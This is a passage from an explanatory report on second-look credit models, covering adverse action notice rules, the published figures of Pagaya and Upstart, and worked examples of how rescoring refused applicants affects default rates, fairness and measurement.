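| Test | Card balances only | Irregular deposits only | Both, labeled by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it accurate? | Yes, for the primary model | Yes, for the second-look model | Yes, for both |
| Does it omit a failure that led to the refusal? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Would it prompt the applicant to check a wrong card balance? | Yes | No | Yes |
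| Would it prompt the applicant to check missing deposits? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does it identify a change that would have led to approval? | One of two | One of two | Both |

The differences matter most when the data contains an error. Suppose the bank account feed missed deposits from a second job, making the applicant's regular income look irregular. A notice that cites only card balances would be true, but the applicant might spend a year paying down debt when a corrected record could have secured the loan at once. A notice that cites only irregular deposits would cause a similar problem if the error were instead a card balance that the applicant had already paid off. The separate FCRA disclosures reduce this second risk somewhat, because they tell the applicant that the lender used a credit report.

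The law does not require a lender to tell applicants what change would have led to approval. Barocas and colleagues distinguish principal reasons, which are the factors that counted against an applicant, from counterfactual explanations, which identify a change that would have produced a different result. "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested" is a principal reason. A counterfactual explanation would be "We would have approved your application if you had earned $5,000 more."

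The two kinds of explanation can point to different models. Another applicant might score 450 on the primary model because of several old defaults, but have an estimated risk of 10.5 percent on the second model, just above the limit. The defaults are the more serious mark against this person, but the easiest way to get a loan is a small improvement on the second model. A notice based only on the primary model would not show this.

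Following advice based on one model can also hurt an applicant's chances with the other. Barocas and colleagues describe a similar problem within a single model, where someone who changes jobs to increase their income also shortens their length of employment, which the model counts too. In a second-look program, the first applicant might use $2,000 of savings to reduce the card debt. That might not be enough to pass the primary model, and the lower bank balance could worsen the second model's estimate. Even a notice with both reasons would not warn the applicant about this.

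### The case for each practice

The best argument for giving only the primary model's reasons, even though the second model also rejected the applicant, is that the lender can verify them. The primary model is explainable, so the notice can state the actual reasons it rejected the applicant. Reasons from an opaque model are estimates that may be wrong, and a wrong reason can lead the applicant to try to fix a problem that does not exist.

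Defenders can add that the second look made nobody worse off, since the lender would otherwise have refused all 2,600 people. If the lender also had to explain the second model's scores, it might drop the program, and 860 people would not get loans.

These are serious policy arguments, but they fit the legal rules poorly. The notice has to explain the decision the lender made under the system it uses, not the decision it would have made without a second model. The worry that explanation duties will discourage useful models applies to any opaque model, yet Regulation B makes no exception for complex ones.

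The argument for using the second model's reasons is that all 2,600 people failed the primary model, so that failure can't explain why the lender refused 1,740 of them and approved the other 860. Suppose the applicant lost 40 points on card balances and the 860 second-look borrowers lost an average of 36. High balances distinguish the applicant from people who passed the primary model, but hardly at all from the second-look borrowers. The lender approved those borrowers and refused the applicant because of their different scores on the second model.

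This argument also fits the antidiscrimination purpose of the notices. Shanklin and colleagues warn that an unfaithful explanation could let a creditor disclose an innocuous reason when the actual basis for a denial was a protected characteristic. If lenders may always cite the primary model, they never have to disclose the basis on which the second model sorted the applicants the first one rejected. Barocas and colleagues note that whoever has the power to choose which factors to disclose can use it in their own interest. A lender with two models can do this by citing the one whose reasons are more convenient.

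But the second model's reasons don't explain why the applicant needed a second look. The lender approved 7,400 people without running that model, and it would have approved this applicant the same way if their card balances had been lower. A notice that leaves out the balances therefore also omits a principal reason, at least on a natural reading of that term.

A notice with separate lists would avoid most of these objections. The lender could give up to two reasons from each model and label them, without ranking card balances against deposits on a single scale. Regulation B already has a comparable format for applications that go to several lenders, where a notice that gives more than one creditor's reasons must make clear which reasons belong to which creditor. Two reasons per model might omit an important third, but the lender is free to list more.

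If the second-look model is explainable, the lender can write such a notice. If the model is opaque, the lender can list only the primary model's reasons, and under the gray-band reading it would violate the notice rules whenever it refused an applicant after running the second model.

The lender might try to avoid this by separating the decisions. It could refuse all 2,600 applicants, send them the primary model's reasons, and only then run the opaque model on its own initiative to choose 860 people to invite back. The other 1,740 would have no new application pending, so the lender could argue that it owed them nothing more. The argument would be weaker if the lender ran the second model routinely after every refusal. Consumer Compliance Outlook explains that the commentary defines a creditor's application procedures to include its actual practices as well as its stated ones. A regulator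 or court might therefore treat the two steps as a single decision.

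## What have second-look lending programs achieved?

People have received loans through second-look programs after lenders first refused them, but very little public evidence isolates the results of opaque models used only for approvals. The largest published totals come from Pagaya Technologies, which rescores applicants whom lenders have refused and arranges for investors to fund the resulting loans. Those totals also include other kinds of lending. Upstart, which supplies credit models to banks and credit unions, publishes large estimated gains in approvals, but lenders also use its model to refuse applicants.

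Judging a program requires knowing, for the same group of refused applicants, how many the second model scored, how many it approved, what interest rates the approved applicants paid, and how often they defaulted compared with the lender's other borrowers. A high approval rate alone could mean that the model finds good borrowers or that the lender set a lenient cutoff.

### The main forms of second look

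US mortgage lenders ran second looks without any model in the 1990s, after newly released federal data showed that they refused Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white applicants. A senior underwriter or a committee read the file again before the lender sent a refusal. The reviewer might notice income that the loan officer had left out, or find that the officer had excused a late payment for one applicant but not for another. These reviews mostly corrected mistakes in applying the lender's existing standards. The reviewer could write down why the decision had changed, and a colleague could check that explanation against the file.

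Alternative-data programs give the lender new information, such as bank account records. According to FinRegLab, about a quarter of US adults have little or no traditional credit history, and as of 2020 about 12.5 percent of adults had too little for the most common scoring models to produce a score. A lender may refuse such a person because it knows too little, and a year of bank account records could change its estimate of the risk. If the lender uses the records only for a second look, an applicant with frequent overdrafts is no worse off, since the lender had already decided to refuse.

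When a bank pilots a machine learning model as a second look, the model may use the same credit file as the primary model but weigh it differently. FinRegLab describes why banks run these pilots, but its discussion of second looks gives no approval or default figures for them.

In the remaining form, an outside firm rescores refused applicants and finds someone else to fund the loans. This can change the decision even if the firm's model and the lender's agree on the applicant's risk. The lender in the running example breaks even at a 10 percent default rate, so it refuses an applicant with a 12 percent chance of default. An investor who earned $150 instead of $100 on each repaid loan would break even at about 14 percent, and so would fund the same applicant at the higher price. Such an approval does not show that the lender's refusal was a mistake.

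### What regulators said in 2019

The five agencies thought second looks might improve access to credit, but their joint statement of December 2019, the *Interagency Statement on the Use of Alternative Data in Credit Underwriting*, contains no data on whether second looks had done so. Three of its sentences discuss second looks, and the rest deal with alternative data in general.

The agencies were most positive about cash-flow data from bank accounts. They thought it could particularly help people with reliable income from several sources rather than a single job. The data usually comes from dependable records, and consumers can control access to it. The agencies expected lenders to take more precautions with data that posed greater risks to consumers. They also suggested that firms might consult their regulators when planning to use alternative data.

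All of this concerns the information used in a decision. The agencies did not discuss models whose decisions a lender cannot explain, so their statement gives little support to a bank that runs an opaque model on ordinary credit files, even if the bank calls the program a second look.

### How Pagaya turns a refusal into a loan

Pagaya calls its original product "decline monetization". According to Pagaya's *2025 Annual Report*, a lender automatically sends its rejected applications to Pagaya, whose model evaluates them. If an applicant passes, the lender makes the loan, which an investment fund or a securitization vehicle can buy. A securitization vehicle pools many loans and sells notes to investors, who are repaid from the borrowers' payments. Pagaya usually raises the money to buy the loans before they are made.

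The lender gains a customer and is paid for originating the loan, while the investors take most of the credit risk. Pagaya's *Our Product Platform* advertises the service as a way to turn declined applications into funded loans "off-balance-sheet". When Pagaya tells lenders that they can approve more people "without incremental risk", it means risk to the lender; the investors can still lose money if borrowers default.

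Pagaya's revenue comes mainly from fees on the volume of loans its network produces, so it earns more when more applicants are approved. It also has reasons to be careful, because US rules require firms that securitize loans to keep some of the credit risk, and investors can stop buying if the loans perform badly. Pagaya tells shareholders that the availability and price of investors' money are critical to its growth. Its five largest securitization investors supplied about 46 percent of its securitization funding in 2025.

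An applicant's chances can therefore depend on what investors want at the time. In its results for the end of 2025, Pagaya reported that it had cut lending in some risk bands that were still profitable but had less predictable outcomes. An applicant in one of those bands could have passed the second look a few months earlier with the same financial record.

Pagaya's technology includes deep learning, a form of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. This probably makes some of Pagaya's decisions hard to trace to specific reasons, though that also depends on its explanation tools. Pagaya's models do not update themselves, and staff must test and approve any change. The lender remains responsible because, as FinRegLab notes, a bank must comply with federal law whether it performs a function itself or pays a vendor to do it.

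### How many applicants get a loan

About 1 percent of the applications that reach Pagaya become funded loans, a share that Pagaya's *Capital Markets* page describes as stable since 2022. The company has evaluated more than $3.6 trillion of applications and funded more than $38 billion of loans, which is also about 1 percent by dollar value.

In the running example, the second-look model approved 860 of 2,600 refused applicants, or 33 percent. If only 1 percent of the 2,600 had ended up with a loan, the second look would have added 26 borrowers and raised the lender's total from 7,400 to 7,426. The share of applications that become loans differs from the approval rate because some people turn down the offer or borrow elsewhere, and a person who applies to several lenders in the network may be counted more than once. Pagaya's model must therefore approve more applicants than end up borrowing,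 but these totals are not enough to calculate how many more.

The 1 percent figure also covers more than second looks. Pagaya reviewed only declined applications in its early years, but it now gets about half its volume from two newer products. In "Dual Look", Pagaya and the lender evaluate an application at the same time, and in "First Look", Pagaya evaluates certain applications before the lender does.

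These products can still be approvals-only. If a lender makes a loan whenever either model approves, the order in which the models run does not affect who gets one. But if the lender refuses anyone who fails Pagaya's First Look, some people will be refused because of Pagaya's model. The newer products also give a second score to people the lender would have approved anyway, and a lender could use those scores to turn some of them away.

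Pagaya's model began with applicants other lenders had rejected and took on a larger role within about five years, which is the kind of expansion FinRegLab advises banks to plan for. Pagaya's network produced $10.5 billion of loans and other assets in 2025, 9 percent more than in 2024. *Pagaya Technologies Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (Jones, 2026) reports $3.6 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up 29 percent from a year earlier. If half the 2025 volume came through First Look and Dual Look, second looks accounted for at most about $5 billion that year.

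### How the loans have performed

Growth in lending does not show whether borrowers repay, and the available evidence on Pagaya's loans is indirect, some of it from the company's own accounts. In its results for the end of 2024, Pagaya said it had revalued its investments in loans and securities, including those from 2021 to 2023, and no longer expected them to have a material effect on its performance. It then earned $81 million in 2025, an improvement of $483 million on the year before, which implies a loss of about $402 million in 2024. Pagaya attributed the improvement partly to asset write-downs returning to normal levels.

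These figures suggest that some loans from those years were worth less than Pagaya had expected, but they do not establish that second looks were the cause. Pagaya's investments covered several products, and rising interest rates can reduce the value of a loan even when the borrower pays on time. The company warns shareholders that its technology "has not yet been extensively tested" in different economic conditions, including downturns.

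Credit rating agencies regularly publish reports on Pagaya's loan pools, but they mainly assess whether investors will be repaid. One agency, KBRA (2026), gave preliminary ratings to a Pagaya pool of unsecured consumer loans that backs $591 million of notes. The notes' "credit enhancement", the cushion that absorbs losses before a note's holders lose money, ranged from 85.90 percent for the safest class to 3.44 percent for one of the riskiest. Roughly speaking, the pool could lose more than four-fifths of its value before holders of the safest notes lost money, but by then a great many borrowers would have defaulted.

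For the same reason, a good rating is weak evidence that the model chose borrowers well. KBRA reviewed earlier Pagaya pools in 2025 and found that investors had received their interest on time. It raised the ratings of some notes, all of which had gained credit enhancement. A pool can achieve these results even with a high default rate if the borrowers who repay are paying enough interest.

Loss rates come closer to showing how second-look loans perform. In one set of April reports, KBRA calculated annualized net losses of 10.20 percent for its Tier 1 index of marketplace consumer loans and 16.93 percent for its Tier 2 index. Net loss measures the money that investors lose after recoveries, not the share of borrowers who default. The indices also cover more than Pagaya's loans and are not restricted to people whom a lender had first refused. KBRA linked that month's changes largely to Pagaya's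 repurchase of nonperforming loans from one of its 2022 pools. When a company can buy back bad loans, a pool's later losses are not a reliable record of how its borrowers repaid.

None of these figures compares second-look borrowers with the lender's other customers. Judging whether a program has failed would require comparing its borrowers' defaults with what the second model predicted and with the price they paid. A high default rate alone would not be enough, because applicants rejected by a competent primary model are riskier on average, and the lender may have charged them more for that risk.

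### Upstart's figures

Upstart's best-known figures describe a different arrangement. Its *Uses, Opportunities, and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in the Financial Services Sector* (2024), a letter to the US Treasury, reports that in 2023 the company's model approved 101 percent more applicants than a "traditional" model, at annual percentage rates 38 percent lower. For example, if the traditional model's rate were 30 percent, Upstart's would be 18.6 percent.

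Upstart produced these numbers itself by comparing its model with a benchmark based on criteria such as credit score and debt-to-income ratio. The result depends heavily on that benchmark, because a simple one is easier to beat than a large bank's existing model. The comparison is also retrospective, and no lender ran the two models side by side and made loans based on each.

Upstart's model both approves and refuses applicants. Upstart told regulators in its *Request for Information and Comment on Financial Institutions' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that it used Shapley values to choose the reasons for adverse action notices. Its model had more than 1,000 variables at the time and more than 1,600 by the end of 2023. Lenders using Upstart therefore rely on a complex model for refusals and on post hoc explanations for the notices, which the approvals-only design is meant to avoid.

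In one of two other internal studies it reports, Upstart reconstructed the lending policies of three banks and applied them to people who had sought loans through Upstart in late 2017. It estimated that its own model could have cut the banks' losses by almost 75 percent while approving the same share of applicants. To keep the approval rate the same, the model must refuse one person the banks would have approved for every additional person it approves. The estimated saving therefore comes from replacing some of the banks' approved applicants, which a second-look program cannot do.

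In the other study, losses on five pools of Upstart loans were 31 to 71 percent lower than the rating agency KBRA had forecast. This is some evidence that KBRA was too pessimistic about loans made between 2017 and 2019. It does not show how refused applicants would have performed, since everyone in the pools had already passed Upstart's model. Upstart also writes that losses differed from its own forecasts by only 5 percent on average, but a footnote gives an average absolute difference of about 13 percent. The first figure may be smaller because overestimates and underestimates canceled out.

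### Why a comparison of whole models does not test a second look

Suppose a lender's primary model approves 7,400 borrowers, of whom 370 will default. The lender tests a more accurate model, which would refuse 360 of the 7,400, including 72 of the future defaulters. It would also approve 860 people the primary model rejected, of whom 60 will default. The lender can replace its primary model or add the new one as a second look. The profit column uses the earlier figures of $100 earned on each repaid loan and $900 lost on each default.

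| System | Loans | Defaults | Default rate | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary model alone | 7,400 | 370 | 5.0% | $370,000 |
| New model alone | 7,900 | 358 | 4.5% | $432,000 |
| Primary model, then new model as second look | 8,260 | 430 | 5.2% | $396,000 |

A comparison of the two whole models would favor the new one, which makes 500 more loans and has 12 fewer defaults. But a lender that used the new model only for a second look would have 60 more defaults than with the old model alone, because it would add the 860 new borrowers without dropping the 360 whom the new model would have refused, 20 percent of whom default.

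The whole-model comparison would also understate the increase in approvals. The second look makes 860 more loans than the primary model alone, but replacing the primary model with the new one adds only 500, because the new model refuses some applicants the primary model approves. A lender therefore cannot use Upstart's figure of 101 percent to predict how many loans a second look would add, even if its existing model matched the benchmark exactly.

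The table assumes the lender knows who will default. In practice, a simulation has to estimate how the 860 would repay, because a lender observes repayment only for people it has lent to. A running second-look program, by contrast, produces real repayment records for some of the people the primary model rejected.

The example also shows the cost of the limitation FinRegLab identifies, that the lender cannot use the better model to screen out poor risks. The lender loses $36,000 on the 360 risky borrowers, which is exactly the difference in profit between the second look and full replacement. The second look is still $26,000 more profitable than the primary model alone, so the lender has a reason to adopt it, but a weaker one than the whole-model comparison implied.

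Second-look programs also don't lower prices for approved borrowers whose risk the primary model overestimates. Suppose one of the 7,400 has a 2 percent chance of default, but the primary model estimates 6 percent and the lender charges accordingly. If the new model replaced the old one, the lender could recognize the lower risk and offer a cheaper loan. Under a second look, the lender never runs the new model on this borrower, who keeps paying the higher rate. For both reasons, FinRegLab concludes that the second-look structure limits the benefits for lenders and borrowers. Upstart's estimate of lower rates comes from using its model to price loans for everyone it approves, so a second-look lender should not expect the same reduction.

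## How does choosing from rejected applicants change the error rate?

Second-look borrowers are usually more likely to default than borrowers the primary model approved, even if the second-look model is better. The second-look model chooses from applicants the primary model rejected, and the applicants any useful model rejects include a high share of people who would default.

### The default rate among second-look approvals

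Among all applicants, a share b would default if they got a loan, and the remaining share g would repay. The primary model rejects a fraction r of the people who would default and a fraction s of those who would repay. As shares of all applicants, the rejected pool therefore contains b·r defaulters and g·s repayers. The second-look model approves a fraction f of the defaulters in that pool and a fraction t of the repayers, which produces b·r·f bad loans and g·s·t good ones. The probability that a second-look approval ends in default is the bad loans divided by all the loans:

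P = b·r·f / (b·r·f + g·s·t)

Suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 applicants in the running example would default and 8,000 would repay. These invented figures describe a riskier population than the one in the earlier profit comparison. The primary model rejects 70 percent of the defaulters (r = 0.70) and 15 percent of the repayers (s = 0.15). It approves the other 600 defaulters and 6,800 repayers, so 8.1 percent of its 7,400 borrowers default. The rejected pool contains 1,400 defaulters and 1,200 repayers, so 53.8 percent of the people in it would default.

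If the second-look model approves 10 percent of the defaulters in the pool (f = 0.10) and 60 percent of the repayers (t = 0.60), it adds 140 bad loans and 720 good ones. The default rate among these 860 borrowers is 16.3 percent, about twice the rate among the primary model's borrowers, even though the second model rejected 90 percent of the defaulters it scored. Adding these loans brings the total to 8,260 and raises the overall default rate from 8.1 to 9.0 percent.

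Dividing bad loans by good ones separates the causes:

bad loans / good loans = (b/g) × (r/s) × (f/t)

The middle term, r/s, depends only on the primary model. Improving that model raises r/s, which makes the second look harder because defaulters make up more of the rejected pool. If the primary model rejected 80 percent of defaulters and only 10 percent of repayers, the pool would contain 1,600 defaulters and 800 repayers. The same second-look model would then add 160 bad loans and 480 good ones, a default rate of 25 percent.

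### Why overlap matters more than overall accuracy

The lender can influence f/t by choosing a different second model. Suppose the 16.3 percent result came from a model that uses bank account records, which the primary model doesn't use. A second candidate uses the same credit file as the primary model, so it has little new information about the people in the pool. To approve a similar number of them, the lender has to set a lenient cutoff, at which the model approves 25 percent of the defaulters and 40 percent of the repayers. This adds 350 bad loans and 480 good ones, so 42.2 percent of the model's borrowers default, and the default rate across all the lender's loans reaches 11.5 percent.

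The lender might not see this coming if it compared the two candidates on all 10,000 applicants. They could have identical overall results:

| | Bank-account model | Credit-file model |
|---|---|---|
| Repayers approved, among all applicants | 7,000 of 8,000 | 7,000 of 8,000 |
| Defaulters approved, among all applicants | 500 of 2,000 | 500 of 2,000 |
| Repayers approved, within the rejected pool | 720 of 1,200 | 480 of 1,200 |
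| Defaulters approved, within the rejected pool | 140 of 1,400 | 350 of 1,400 |
| Default rate of second-look loans | 16.3% | 42.2% |

Both models are more accurate than the primary model, which approved 6,800 repayers and 600 defaulters. Part of the credit-file model's accuracy comes from catching 450 of those 600 defaulters, while the bank-account model would catch only 240. But a second-look lender never runs either model on those 600 people, because the primary model already approved them. The lender needs a second model that approves repayers the primary model rejected without also approving the defaulters it rejected.

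Gradwohl, Shapira and Tenneholtz (2025), in *Fairness under Competition*, give a formula for how often two models both refuse someone who would have repaid:

probability of two wrong refusals = β₁β₂ + ρσ₁σ₂

Here β₁ and β₂ are the two models' wrong-refusal rates among all repayers, each σ is the square root of β(1 − β), and ρ is the correlation between the two models' decisions about repayers. In the example, β₁ is 0.15 and β₂ is 0.125. If the decisions were uncorrelated, only about 150 of the 8,000 repayers would fail both models. The bank-account model's correlation of 0.35 raises that to about 480, and the credit-file model's correlation of 0.60 raises it to about 720.

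Research on hiring suggests that such correlations can be large. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had unrelated preferences, about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model, around 20 percent got none. Reusing the same data has a similar effect. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) examined applicants scored by models from the company pymetrics. Applicants could take its tests only once every 330 days, so different models kept scoring the same test results. About 10 percent of those who applied four times failed every time.

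Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that using one algorithm across a whole field makes it more likely that some people are rejected everywhere. Their argument concerns whole markets, but a single lender has a narrower problem. It adopts a second model to catch the primary model's wrong refusals, and the second model can't do that if it repeats them.

Models that use the same kind of data can still make different errors. Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, compared a widely used credit score with a machine learning model built from the same kind of credit-file information. They used a panel of one million US households and counted a default when someone fell at least 90 days behind on any debt within two years. Among people with subprime scores, the second-lowest of five risk categories, 44 percent defaulted. The rate was 48 percent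 among those the model also rated subprime, but 17 percent among those it placed one category higher, in near prime.

These figures allow a rough simulation of a second look. If a lender rejected everyone with a subprime score and then approved those the model placed in near prime or better, it would approve about a third of the rejected pool, and about 14 percent of those approved would default. In the formula, f would be about 0.11 and t about 0.50, much closer to the bank-account model than to the credit-file model. The simulation is only rough because the people in the data were not a pool of refused applicants, and their defaults were on debts they already had or later obtained. An extra loan might have pushed some of them into default.

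### Why a second look cannot remove existing wrong approvals

Let A be the set of people the primary model approves, S the set the second-look model approves from the rejected pool, and D everyone who would default. Before the second look, the lender's wrong approvals are the people in both A and D. Afterwards they are the people in D who belong to either A or S. Nobody is in both A and S, because the second model only scores people outside A, so:

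wrong approvals = |A ∩ D| + |S ∩ D|

The second term is a number of people, so it cannot be negative. Adding an approval rule therefore cannot reduce the number of wrong approvals and, by the same reasoning, cannot increase the number of wrong refusals.

This is true no matter how good the second model is. A perfect one would approve all 1,200 repayers in the pool and none of the defaulters, and the lender would still have its original 600 bad loans. But its default rate would fall to 7.0 percent, because the same 600 defaults would be spread over more loans. A second look lowers the lender's overall default rate only if the new borrowers default less often than the existing ones, or less than 8.1 percent of the time in this example.

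The alternative is to use the more accurate model for everyone:

| System | Good loans | Bad loans | Default rate | Wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary model alone | 6,800 | 600 | 8.1% | 1,200 |
| Bank-account model alone | 7,000 | 500 | 6.7% | 1,000 |
| Primary model, then bank-account model | 7,520 | 740 | 9.0% | 480 |
| Primary model, then credit-file model | 7,280 | 950 | 11.5% | 720 |

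Replacing the primary model reduces both kinds of error. Compared with replacement, the second look with the bank-account model results in fewer than half as many wrong refusals but 240 more wrong approvals. Which system is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does, and the lender and its applicants may disagree about that.

The proof assumes that the lender leaves its primary model unchanged. A lender could instead raise the primary cutoff once it has a second look. The primary model would then reject some of the 600 defaulters, and the second model could screen them out. But the primary model would also reject some repayers it used to approve, and those who then failed the second model would lose a loan they would previously have received. The lender would in effect be using the second model to refuse people, even though that model formally only turns refusals into approvals.

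### The winner's curse

In an auction for something of uncertain value, the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated it most. Economists call this the winner's curse. A lender faces a similar problem when applicants can go from one lender to another. Broecker (1990), in *Credit-Worthiness Tests and Interbank Competition*, modeled banks that use imperfect and independent tests. As the number of banks increases, more applicants pass at least one test, and the average creditworthiness of borrowers declines.

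The effect can be large even when every lender is equally competent. Suppose all 2,600 people the primary model rejected apply to a second lender, whose model is just as accurate but makes independent errors. It approves 85 percent of the 1,200 who would repay (1,020 people) and 30 percent of the 1,400 who would default (420 people). The default rate on these loans is 29.2 percent, compared with 8.1 percent at the first lender, entirely because a larger share of the second lender's applicants would default.

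Shaffer (1997), in *The Winner's Curse in Banking*, a working paper later published in a journal, shows how quickly the chance of a wrong approval grows with the number of banks. If each of 20 banks independently classifies 90 percent of applicants correctly, a bad borrower has a 10 percent chance of approval at any one bank but an 88 percent chance of approval by at least one of them. Shaffer calculates that the banks would have the same loss rate if they all shared a single test that was right only about 53 percent of the time, because a rejected borrower would then gain nothing by applying to another bank.

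When a second look's errors are independent of the first review's, wrongly refused applicants get another chance at approval, but so does every correctly refused applicant. A second look works well only when its new information leads the lender to approve many more applicants who will repay than applicants who will default.

Shaffer also looked for the winner's curse in US bank data from 1986 to 1995. New banks should suffer most, because they attract a backlog of applicants refused by established banks. Their loan losses were low in the first year, then roughly double those of mature banks in years three through six. Among nearly 3,000 mature banks, losses were higher in metropolitan areas with more competitors. This pattern held for commercial loans but was not statistically significant for consumer loans, possibly because consumer lenders already rely on the same credit bureau data. Shaffer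 acknowledges that the data cannot rule out other explanations, such as looser standards in competitive markets.

More recent evidence comes from *Searching for Approval* (Agarwal, Grigsby and colleagues, 2024), which studied about 1.3 million US mortgages and counted how many times each borrower had applied for credit in the preceding 45 days. Borrowers who had applied more often were less likely to repay, even after the economists accounted for characteristics such as credit score and debt relative to income. Credit bureaus don't show a lender the applications made to other lenders during those 45 days, so the lender cannot adjust for them.

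A second-look lender has the advantage of knowing that its own primary model rejected the applicant, and can allow for that, but it may not know if other lenders have recently rejected the applicant too.

Even within one lender, choosing applicants whom the primary model rejected but a second model rates highly tends to select the second model's mistakes. Every model overestimates some applicants, and these applicants are more likely than average to be among them. Albanesi and Vamossy's results show this pattern. In all ten combinations where their model placed people in a better risk category than the credit score did, more people defaulted than the model had predicted. The differences were mostly small. For example, among people with subprime scores whom the model classed as prime, the predicted default rate was 7.2 percent and the actual rate was 8.3 percent.

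### Models trained on approved borrowers

Lenders see repayment only on loans they have made, so a second-look model usually has to score the people who are missing from its training data.

A different mix of applicants changes the default rate among approvals even if the model's error rates stay the same. Suppose a lender tests its second-look model on the 7,400 borrowers the primary model approved, of whom 600 default. The second-look model approves 10 percent of the defaulters (60) and 60 percent of the repayers (4,080), so its approvals have a default rate of 1.4 percent. If it approves the same shares of defaulters and repayers in the rejected pool, the default rate is 16.3 percent. A lender that expected the test result to carry over would underestimate the default rate by a factor of more than ten.

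The lending company Monedo once approved 1,967 applications for small loans in Spain at random, which gives a rare direct measurement of how much applicants in general can differ from those a lender normally accepts. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) reports that 66 percent of the randomly approved loans went bad, compared with 39 percent of the loans Monedo had made in its normal business. The random group included people Monedo would have approved anyway, so the rate among those it would have refused was presumably even higher.

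The model's error rates are also likely to get worse. Many machine learning models are built from decision trees, which divide applicants into groups at values that occur in the training data. Kozodoi and colleagues point out that such models cannot extrapolate beyond those values. If hardly any approved borrower used more than 80 percent of their card limits, a tree-based model would treat an applicant at 98 percent much like one at 80 percent. A logistic regression would continue the trend, although it might not hold that far out.

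A subtler problem arises if past approvals depended on something missing from the data. For example, loan officers may have approved people with a recent missed payment only when they had a convincing explanation. Because those borrowers mostly repaid, the model learns that a recent missed payment is not very serious. It then underestimates the risk of rejected applicants who missed a payment and had no such explanation.

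Testing on approved borrowers can hide all of these problems. In a simulation, Kozodoi and colleagues measured the share of bad loans among the applicants a model would accept. The share was 1.4 percent in tests on previously accepted applicants, but 21 percent on a representative sample of new applicants.

### Fair stages and unequal results

A two-stage system can treat two groups differently even when each model treats them alike. In *Fairness Under Composition*, Dwork and Ilvento (2018) examine systems in which a person mainly needs one approval from several decision-makers, such as lenders. In one example, everyone in the first group has a 75 percent chance of approval. In the second group, half the people are certain to be approved and half have a 50 percent chance, so the average is also 75 percent. After two independent attempts, 93.75 percent of the first group have an approval,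 compared with 87.5 percent of the second, because another attempt doesn't help people who were already certain to succeed.

Dwork and Ilvento caution against reading too much into this gap. The second attempt narrowed the difference between the best and worst individual chances from 50 percentage points to 25. Forcing the group averages to match would mean ignoring real differences between applicants. But a second attempt can widen the difference between individuals when their chances are low, as they are for most people in a rejected pool. Two applicants with chances of 10 and 20 percent on each attempt have chances of 19 and 36 percent over two attempts, so the difference grows from 10 points to 17.

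Overlapping errors can create a gap that is harder to defend. Suppose the 8,000 repayers in the running example belong to two groups of equal size, and the lender uses the bank-account model for its second look:

| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Wrong refusals by the primary model | 600 (15%) | 600 (15%) |
| Wrong refusals by the second model, if run on everyone | 500 (12.5%) | 500 (12.5%) |
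| Wrong refusals by both | 120 | 360 |
| Final approval rate among repayers | 97% | 91% |

The second look approves 480 of the 600 wrongly refused people in group X but only 240 of the 600 in group Y, even though an auditor who tested each model separately on all applicants would find no difference between the groups. This could happen if people in group Y tend to have both short credit histories and little activity in their bank accounts, so that both models rate the same people as risky. To find the difference, the auditor would have to test the second model on the rejected applicants alone, or check the final decisions.

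Gradwohl and colleagues tested a related effect on Lending Club loans, using two simulated lenders. The data had no demographic information, so they compared mortgage holders with non-holders. They adjusted each lender's model to treat the two groups more equally, then measured the gap between the groups in who received at least one offer. When both lenders served the same borrowers, the adjustment widened this gap in 16 to 30 percent of runs, even with the largest training samples. The models were simple and the data came from one source, so these percentages may not apply to a real second look.

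*Fair Pipelines* (2017) finds that a group's disadvantages multiply in hiring when candidates must pass both an interview and a final decision. If one group's success rate is 10 percent higher than another's at each stage, it is 21 percent higher overall. A second look works differently because passing either stage is enough. A favorable second stage can therefore offset a disadvantage from the first, and a lender might choose its second model partly for that reason. Under either arrangement, equal rates at each stage do not establish equal results.

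### Can a higher default rate be acceptable?

Defenders of second looks can accept these figures and still argue that a 16.3 percent default rate is not in itself a failure, since 720 of the 860 second-look borrowers repay. If the price of the loans covers the losses and the borrowers can afford the payments, the program may benefit both the lender and the borrowers.

The lender would have to charge more for second-look loans. At the earlier figures of $100 earned on each repaid loan and $900 lost on each default, it would lose $54,000 on its 860 second-look loans. To break even, it would have to earn $175 on each repaid loan, or about $656 with the credit-file model.

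A profit formula that Kozodoi and colleagues use can turn this into interest rates. For a loan repaid in a single payment, and before the costs of funding and running the business, the break-even rate is:

i = PD × LGD / (1 − PD × LGD)

PD is the probability of default, and LGD (loss given default) is the share of the amount owed that the lender fails to recover. With an LGD of 80 percent, the lender needs to charge 6.9 percent to the primary model's borrowers, 15.0 percent to those the bank-account model adds, and 50.9 percent to those the credit-file model adds.

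Shaffer's model supports part of this reply. Losses rise as refused applicants try more banks, but the banks' combined profits can also rise if enough of the additional borrowers are good and each good loan earns enough.

But pricing works only if the lender knows the risk. A lender that set its price using the 1.4 percent default rate from its test on approved borrowers would charge far too little. Raising the price can also increase the risk, because larger payments are harder to make. Agarwal and colleagues argue that people who expect to be refused elsewhere are more willing to take an expensive loan, so lenders that charge more attract riskier borrowers. A price increase meant to cover the 16.3 percent rate might therefore push that rate higher.

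The borrowers who repay also bear the cost of those who don't. The lender would charge the 720 who repay much less if it could tell them from the 140 who don't, but at approval the model classified all of them as acceptable.

Affordability has to be checked separately, because a high enough price can make almost any default rate profitable on paper. A lender that earned $700 on each repaid loan would make money with the credit-file model, even though 350 of the 830 second-look borrowers defaulted.

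## What can a lender and its regulator still measure?

A lender that prices its second-look loans for a 16.3 percent default rate has to find out whether borrowers default at that rate. It can eventually learn this from their payment records, but it has none for the 1,740 applicants it refused.

### Which mistakes appear in the records

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) calls data selectively labeled when earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes. In its main example, a court learns whether a defendant returns for a hearing only if the judge releases them. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) faces the same problem when it compares an algorithm with bail judges, because the data showed crime outcomes only for the defendants those judges had released.

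The second look with the bank-account model produces this pattern:

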